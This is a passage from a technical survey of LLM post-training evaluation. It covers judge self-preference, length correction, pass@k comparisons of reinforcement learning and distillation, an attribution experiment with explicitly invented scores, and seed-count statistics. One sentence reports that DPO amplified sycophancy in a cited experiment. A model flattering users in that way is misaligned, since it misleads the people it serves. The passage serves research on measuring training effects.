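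Hiding the models' names does little to reduce the bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that hiding identities removed only about 8% of the bias. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the evaluators could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, yet a small trained classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer with 82.4% accuracy. Warning GPT-4 about the bias did not reduce it, but calibrating its verdicts on a separate set of examples cut a measure of its biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3.

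Some apparent favouritism may be error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge may prefer its own wrong answer to a hard question because it can't tell which answer is right. The paper proposes measuring how often the judge prefers a wrong answer from another model of similar ability, and using that rate as the baseline. A student that has inherited its teacher's misconceptions would benefit from the same kind of error.

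### Length and layout

Evaluators also reward features that are not specific to the teacher. On the original AlpacaEval, models could raise their win rate by writing longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the correction that most later work uses. *RainbowPO* (2024) explains that the correction fits a logistic regression to predict the evaluator's choice from the prompt, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. The corrected win rate is the prediction for answers of equal length. The correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98.

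Other researchers worked on training, including Park and colleagues in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). The DPO loss sums changes in log-probability over a response's tokens, so the same change per token counts five times as much in a 500-token response as in a 100-token one. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that this makes DPO favour length for its own sake, and reports that students trained with a modified loss got better results while writing 10% to 40% less.

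If a gain disappears after the length correction, the student may have learned little except to write more. But the correction is imperfect. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending only on the answer length it was asked for. A correction can also penalise a student whose answers are longer because they include steps that used to be missing. Reporting win rates with and without the correction, as Sun, Li and colleagues did for Zephyr, at least shows whether a conclusion depends on it.

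Length correction doesn't remove the effects of layout or tone. Li and colleagues tried to remove these by having Qwen3-8B rewrite the students' answers before evaluation. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewriting targeted style and to 9.8% when it targeted format. But it also fell to 11.2% when the rewriting only changed the wording, so much of the drop may come from having a third model rewrite the text. For Llama and Gemini, changing only the wording barely affected the score, while removing either style or format lowered it by about 4 points, which is stronger evidence that style and format contribute to leakage.

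### Accuracy over many attempts

Benchmarks with fixed answers avoid most of these problems, but an average score on them still doesn't show how the student improved. Researchers often look further with pass@k. If a student solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If its chance on each attempt is 0.01%, that figure falls to 2.5%.

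A gain that persists at large $k$ is evidence for distillation, because a teacher's text can supply solutions that the student would almost never write. A gain only at small $k$ suggests that the student has become more reliable at what it could already do.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses no teacher text. The trained models did better on single attempts, but the untrained ones overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, an untrained 32B model was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$. Lucky guesses didn't seem to explain this. For 25 school mathematics problems that the untrained model rarely solved, the researchers read its solutions and found at least one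 sound solution to 24 of them.

A 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, beat its base model at every $k$. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can expand what a model can solve and that current reinforcement learning does not. The claim about distillation rests on a single model, which had trained on about 800,000 of DeepSeek-R1's responses.

#### Distillation without a gain at large k

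Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, show that distillation doesn't always increase the share of problems a model can solve when given many attempts. They compared two distilled versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. DeepSeek's version solved 70.0% of the AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts, against 56.7% for the undistilled model. They trained the second version on correct solutions by QwQ-32B, using only problems that the undistilled model had already solved at least once in 256 attempts. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 60% to 68%, but the undistilled model caught up when both were given many attempts per problem.

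They infer that distillation expands what a student can solve only if it brings new knowledge. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of new knowledge. The student had already solved 97.2% of the training problems, so the filter removed very few of them. DeepSeek's version also had a different teacher and more than 25 times as many examples. The result shows that a student can gain 8 points from a stronger model's text without a lasting gain in pass@k, so the absence of such a gain doesn't rule out distillation.

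#### Gains at large k without a teacher

Reinforcement learning sometimes raises pass@k. In a controlled study, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that the trained model could reliably solve, within 16 attempts, hard problems that the pretrained model almost never solved in 1,024. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent's best of two attempts beat the untrained model's best of sixteen. The effect may also depend on the model's starting point. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning lowered pass@32 when applied after SFT but raised it when applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint.

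These results weaken the case that the Olmo 3 student's higher pass@k, measured up to $k=32$, is a sign of distillation. Models trained without any teacher text often lead at that many attempts too, so the comparison would need a much larger $k$.

#### Whether the curves really cross

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied to Yue and colleagues that base models often reach right answers through bad reasoning. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts a right answer only if a language model also grades the reasoning as correct. By this measure, the trained 32B model scored higher than its base model at every $k$ up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and 2025.

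That reply depends on the judge, and *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) found that the judge hardly checks the reasoning. The researchers took 720 correct solutions and changed one number in the middle of each. The metric's judge approved 92% of the altered solutions and 90% of the originals. It also approved 71% of solutions whose final answer the researchers had made incorrect. The metric does separate older models like those Wen and colleagues tested, but it's unclear what it measures.

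*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) avoids using a judge by counting only problems that a model solves in at least a set share of its attempts. This excludes lucky guesses, but also rare solutions that may have come from a teacher.

Many of the crossings may be noise. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, retested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one showed a statistically supported crossing, and that result didn't survive a correction for multiple tests. Small benchmarks are especially weak evidence. *What Broke & Why* (2026) cites a fall in pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633 as evidence of narrowing, but on its 30 problems that is a difference of one problem.

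Length limits can also hide or create a crossing, because untrained models tend to write longer responses and get cut off more often. For one 1.5B model, Yang found no crossing at a limit of 8,000 tokens, an unsupported one at 16,000 and a supported one at 32,000. On 1,060 new competition problems with the longest limit, two 1.5B models fell behind their untrained version at large $k$, but two 7B models did not.

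The loss is real in some cases, although the idealised formula predicts that rewarding correct answers raises the odds of a correct answer on every problem. Yang traces the loss to 2% to 3% of problems on which training locks the student into one wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts. Afterwards, it solved one of them 105 times and the other never. In Yang's own training runs, all four students trained with GRPO fell behind after about 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096. A student trained by SFT from the same starting model stayed ahead throughout.

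### Problems the student never solved before

A more direct test uses only problems that the student always failed before training. If the trained student solves some of them, that is evidence of distillation, especially if the teacher can solve most of the newly solved problems. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a problem as newly solved only if the untrained model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, which excludes problems it failed by running out of tokens.

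Eight failed attempts don't show that the student couldn't solve a problem before training. A student with a 10% success rate fails eight times in a row 43% of the time, and has a 57% chance of solving the problem at least once in eight more attempts, even without training. The baseline therefore needs a second set of attempts by the untrained student.

The same effect can make training look harmful. Kim and colleagues report that reinforcement learning sacrifices hard problems. By one of their measures, 16.7% of the problems solved one to four times in 256 attempts before training were never solved afterwards. By a rough calculation, an unchanged student would lose about 14% of such problems by chance. Their filtered distillation lost 38.9%, which is harder to attribute to chance, though the group contained only 18 problems.

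If a student solves a problem that its untrained version failed thousands of times, that doesn't prove a teacher was involved. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained without a teacher's text solved three AIME 2025 problems that its untrained version had failed 4,096 times. It produced only 15 correct solutions to the three problems, so its success rate on them was still very low.

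### Beating the teacher and leaving the training domain

A student that outscores its teacher probably learned something from the ranking or already had strengths that the teacher lacked. Kim and colleagues give an example of copying alone. Their teacher, a model trained with reinforcement learning, scored 74.8% on MATH-500. The student was the same model before reinforcement learning, and it scored 62.6%. SFT on the teacher's correct solutions raised the student's score to 74.2%, just short of the teacher's, while training on its own correct solutions raised it only to 63.4%.

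A student can outscore its teacher through distillation because DPO can exaggerate the teacher's traits, as it did with sycophancy in Blank and colleagues' experiment. If the evaluator rewards the exaggerated trait, the student will score higher than its teacher. Comparing their scores is most reliable on a benchmark that checks answers with a program and gives both models enough tokens to finish.

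Tasks outside the training domain provide another check. A student that has learned a general standard of quality should improve on subjects that the training prompts never covered, while copied facts and solution methods should help mainly with the subjects they came from. Broad gains are only weak evidence of preference learning, however, because general habits such as writing out each step can also come from a teacher and help on almost every task. For example, the gains that Lee, Zhou and colleagues found outside mathematics may have come from teachers that were much stronger than the student in those subjects.

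A lack of improvement is just as ambiguous. Wen and colleagues' trained model didn't improve on Minerva, which contains many physics problems and free-form answers. The model was trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, so either the subject or the answer format could be responsible. Rewriting the physics problems to have whole-number answers would separate the two explanations.

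## A worked attribution experiment

A small team could combine the main controls in one experiment. The experiment needs a student, a stronger model that serves as both teacher and judge, and an equal judge, meaning one no more capable than the student. A copy of the student with written grading instructions can serve as the equal judge. The student writes two responses to each prompt, and each judge picks the better one. The stronger model also writes its own response. If it doesn't prefer its own response to the student response it rejected, the team drops the prompt from every run.

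The scores in the table are invented. They represent the percentage of correct answers on a benchmark that a program grades, so no evaluator's taste affects the result.

| Run | Training data | Invented score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 50 |
| Shuffled labels | DPO on the student's own pairs, labels from a coin flip | 52 |
| Equal judge | DPO on the same pairs, labels from the equal judge | 56 |
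| Strong judge | DPO on the same pairs, labels from the stronger model | 58 |
| Teacher text | DPO with the teacher's response in place of the chosen one | 64 |
| Imitation | SFT on the teacher's responses | 60 |

The first three DPO runs use the same text and differ only in their labels. The teacher-text run keeps the strong-judge run's rejected responses and replaces only the chosen ones. Most of these runs have a precedent: the coin-flip rewards in *Spurious Rewards*, the small PaLM 2 judge in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, and the SFT baseline in *Olmo 3*.

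DPO with the teacher's text gains 14 points. Random labels, which carry no information, produce two of them. Ranking by a model no better than the student adds four, using a stronger judge adds two more, and using the teacher's text adds the remaining six. A developer without a stronger model could expect to reach 56 instead of 64.

The six points reflect more than distillation, because the teacher's responses also widen the quality gap within each pair and introduce the authorship shortcut that Curci and colleagues studied.

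### The split depends on the order

In the imitation run, SFT on the teacher's responses raises the student's score from 50 to 60. By this measure, the teacher's text accounts for ten points instead of six, and everything else adds only four.

Both calculations are correct, because the two ingredients overlap. Training on the student's own ranked pairs gains 8 points and imitation gains 10, so independent effects would add up to 18. The actual gain is 14. The difference is the interaction:

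$$64 - 60 - 58 + 50 = -4$$

A negative interaction can mean that both ingredients teach the same thing, such as writing out each step, or that few questions remain that the student could learn to answer. A positive interaction would mean that one ingredient makes the other more useful, as when Gemma-2-2B gained from DPO only after a short stage of SFT.

Overlaps of this size occur in practice. In *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) distilled Qwen3-14B into a 4B student with on-policy distillation and tested two kinds of preparation, a short stage of SFT for the student and reinforcement learning for the teacher. The student averaged 29.2% with neither, 35.3% with SFT alone, 42.2% with reinforcement learning alone, and 43.8% with both. The student's SFT added 6.1 points on its own but only 1.6 when the teacher had also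 been prepared. The comparison isn't a perfect two-by-two design, because in the combined run the student's SFT used text from the improved teacher.

### Averaging over orders

The Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a joint gain, averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be added. In the invented example, the teacher's text adds ten points if it comes first and six if it comes last, so its share is eight. Training on the student's own ranked pairs adds eight points if it comes first and four if it comes last, so its share is six. For Acikgoz and colleagues' results, the shares are about 10.8 points for the teacher's preparation and 3.9 for the student's.

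With a set $N$ of $n$ factors, the share of factor $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the score with only the factors in $S$ present, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those factors come before $i$. The shares always add up to the total gain.

A team making a decision needs to know how its own score would change, not imitation's Shapley share of eight points, even though the shares add up to the total gain. A team that might lose access to its teacher would lose six points, while a team that has only the starting model would gain ten from imitation.

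The shares also depend on which factors the team lists. If it counts "running any training at all" as a third factor, worth the two points from the shuffled run, the teacher's share falls from 8 to 3.3 points, training gets 8.3 and ranking gets 2.3, although no score has changed. This happens because neither the ranking nor the teacher's text has any effect without training, so each contributes nothing in any order that adds it before training. Treating the shuffled run as the baseline makes more sense. The remaining twelve points then split into seven for the teacher's text and five for the ranking.

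This split still relies on SFT for the score from training on teacher text without ranking. DPO can't provide that score, because shuffling the labels also removes imitation. The imitation run therefore changes the loss function as well as the data. If SFT works poorly for the student, as it did in the Olmo 3 experiment, the calculation will underestimate the contribution of the teacher's text.

The design also omits one combination, the teacher's text with labels from the equal judge. Without it, the experiment can't show whether the stronger judge still adds two points when the teacher writes the chosen responses. It may not, since even a modest judge can usually recognize a much better response. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) has a similar gap. It compares two model sizes and two training methods, full fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.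 It has no results for full fine-tuning of the 7B model. Because the training method made little difference at 3B, Li infers that size explains why the algorithms rank differently at 7B. That is plausible, but the missing runs are needed to test whether the training method's effect depends on model size.

### What to hold fixed

Every run should use the same prompts and number of pairs. Tokens are harder to match, because SFT uses one response per prompt and DPO uses two. The team could run SFT twice, once with the same number of passes as DPO and once with double that number, and report both results. It should also match the average length of chosen and rejected responses across the runs, or at least publish the lengths.

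The team should also try the same number of settings for SFT and DPO. The best of eight equally good runs beats the average by about 1.4 standard deviations through luck alone, so a method that gets eight attempts has an advantage over a baseline that gets one. The team should compare settings on questions kept out of the final evaluation, then train the final models with fresh random seeds. The shuffled run should copy the settings of the ranked runs, since it tests what those settings do when the rankings carry no information.

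An experiment can't change which model writes the responses while holding everything else fixed, because the quality and style of the text and the difference between the two responses in each pair also change. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* found that the two responses in a pair shared 39% of their distinct tokens on average when Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote both, but 24% when GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen one.

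The team could score all responses with a reward model and compare only pairs with similar score gaps. But teacher pairs with a small gap are mostly those where the teacher did unusually badly or the student unusually well, so the result may not apply to other pairs. The ranking's share would probably grow if the student wrote eight responses per prompt, because a judge can help little when choosing between only two.

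### How many runs a two-point difference needs

Two of the steps in the example are only two points. The same recipe can give scores that far apart when only the random seed changes, which controls things like the order of the training data. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, gives the standard formula for the number of seeds each arm needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level,

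$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\cdot 2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score between seeds. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

| Standard deviation between seeds | Seeds per arm for 1 point | For 2 points | For 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 63 | 16 | 2 |
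| 5 | 392 | 98 | 11 |

The smallest entries are too low, because the formula treats $\sigma$ as known. Published values of $\sigma$ vary widely. *QLPO* (2026) reports 0.4 to 0.7 points for averages over five benchmarks. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), most values for individual subjects lie between one and three points, and the largest is 6.9. Averaging over several benchmarks can therefore reduce the number of seeds needed, though it can hide a change that affects only one benchmark.

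A few seeds also give a poor estimate of $\sigma$. Li reports 0.61 points from three seeds and 2.27 from five, both for DPO on the same 1.5B model and the GSM8K benchmark. The three-seed estimate is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 3.8.

Li also found that many runs with different seeds were identical because the data shuffler ignored the seed. DPO, for example, scored exactly 51.18% three times. After Li fixed this, three new runs averaged 49.08%. A team that trusted the three matching scores would have thought the result was precise when it was about two points too high. It's worth checking that a new seed changes the model before launching the full experiment.

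Too few seeds can hide real effects as well. Li compared 19 variants of DPO with the original, using five seeds each, and found that none was significantly better. The best variant, ORPO, scored 4.12 points higher, but the difference wasn't significant after correcting for 19 comparisons. Li concludes that changing the loss function brings negligible gains. But if two methods both vary by 2.27 points between seeds, five seeds can reliably detect only differences of about four points or more, even without the correction. Several variants could therefore be two or three points better. In the six-run design, correcting for the four steps would take about 40% more seeds.

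Besides the choice of seed, error comes from the benchmark's limited sample of possible questions and from the model, which may answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that when two models with accuracy near $p$ each answer the same $N$ questions once, the standard error of their difference is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. At 55% accuracy on 500 questions, the 95% confidence interval is ±4.4 points. Narrowing it to ±2 points would take about 2,400 questions.

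Comparing the models question by question and averaging several answers to each question makes much smaller differences detectable. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for a significant result if the analysis ignores which questions each model got right. Comparing them question by question reduces this to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

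More training seeds can't remove the error from the choice of questions, because every run answers the same ones. The runs themselves also vary, and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that this variation was about twice the sampling error of its 1,000-question test. A confidence interval should therefore account for both sources of error. The team can repeatedly resample its seeds and questions with replacement, recalculate each step of the split each time, and report the range that contains 95% of the results.

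The experiment can also use the same seeds in each arm and compare runs that share a seed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) did this for DPO and SFT with five seeds. The average gain in one of its scores was 0.089, with a standard deviation of only 0.010 across seeds. Pairing runs this way helps when a seed that raises the score in one arm tends to raise it in the other.

Neighbouring steps share a run, so their errors are linked. If the strong-judge run scores 58 by luck and its true average is 57, the split attributes one point too many to the judge and one too few to the teacher's text. Extra seeds are therefore most useful for the runs in the middle of the sequence. An interaction combines four scores rather than two, so if all four vary across seeds, detecting it takes about twice as many seeds per run as detecting a difference of the same size between two runs.

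This is affordable for small models. Li's roughly 240 runs, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, took about 235 GPU-hours and cost about $705. At that rate, running 16 seeds for each of the five trained arms would cost about $235, plus the cost of writing and judging the responses. However, Li's runs were short, and a full post-training recipe costs much more per run.

### The closest published designs

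*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* shares the most arms with this design. Its experiments train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and author. The table shows score changes on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Each figure averages 18 checkpoints from one training run.

| Source of the chosen responses | DPO | SFT on the chosen responses |
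|---|---|---|
| The student, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge | +0.6 / +2.7 | −0.9 / +2.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, always preferred to the student | −6.9 / −4.4 | +0.5 / +2.7 |

Replacing the student's chosen responses with GPT-4 Turbo's lowered the score by more than seven points with DPO, but raised it by between 0.2 and 1.4 points with SFT. One SFT figure may be a misprint, since the paper gives identical results for −0.9 and for SFT on a different dataset, but this doesn't affect the DPO results.

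The experiment has no shuffled labels, no equal judge and no repeated seeds. Its standard deviations are calculated across checkpoints of one run, and Verma points out that these can't stand in for variation between seeds. Using the best checkpoint instead of the average would also change the results. For DPO on the student's own pairs, the gain on the first version would rise from 0.6 to 4.0.

Huang and Goyal vary both the author of the responses and the labelling rule, and label the same pairs in two ways, but they have no shuffled-label run, equal judge or SFT run. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee et al.) compares SFT with DPO for a weak and a strong teacher but has no shuffled-label run. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* compares an equal and a stronger judge but has no arm with teacher-written responses.

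Researchers have also applied the Shapley value to training data, though not to authors and judges. In *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) divided UltraFeedback into nine parts by prompt source. Training a model on every combination would take 511 runs. They avoided this by training on one source after another, each time using the latest student as the new reference policy. In the idealised setting, each source then multiplies the odds of one response over another by a fixed factor, whichever sources came before it, so the results for all the other combinations can be calculated from nine models, one for each source.

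Real training came reasonably close. Changing the order of the sources, or calculating a combination instead of training it, shifted the model's preferences by at most twice as much as rerunning the same training with a new seed. The method can score existing responses but can't write new ones. It also describes training on sources in sequence rather than on a mixture. Training on two identical sources in sequence moves the student twice as far as training on one, whereas training on a mixture of them has the same end point as training on one. Tamine and colleagues stress that the values depend on the evaluator, and ShareGPT and UltraChat stood apart from the other sources under one of their three reward models.

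*ShapleyLaw* (2026) takes another shortcut for the languages in a pretraining dataset, dividing the fall in loss within a single training run according to the language of the examples behind each update. Neither shortcut can separate an author's contribution from a judge's. Languages and prompt sources come as separate examples, but an author and a judge both shape the same preference pair, so no set of pairs contains only the judge's contribution. The team therefore has to train a model for each of the six combinations of two authors and three kinds of label.
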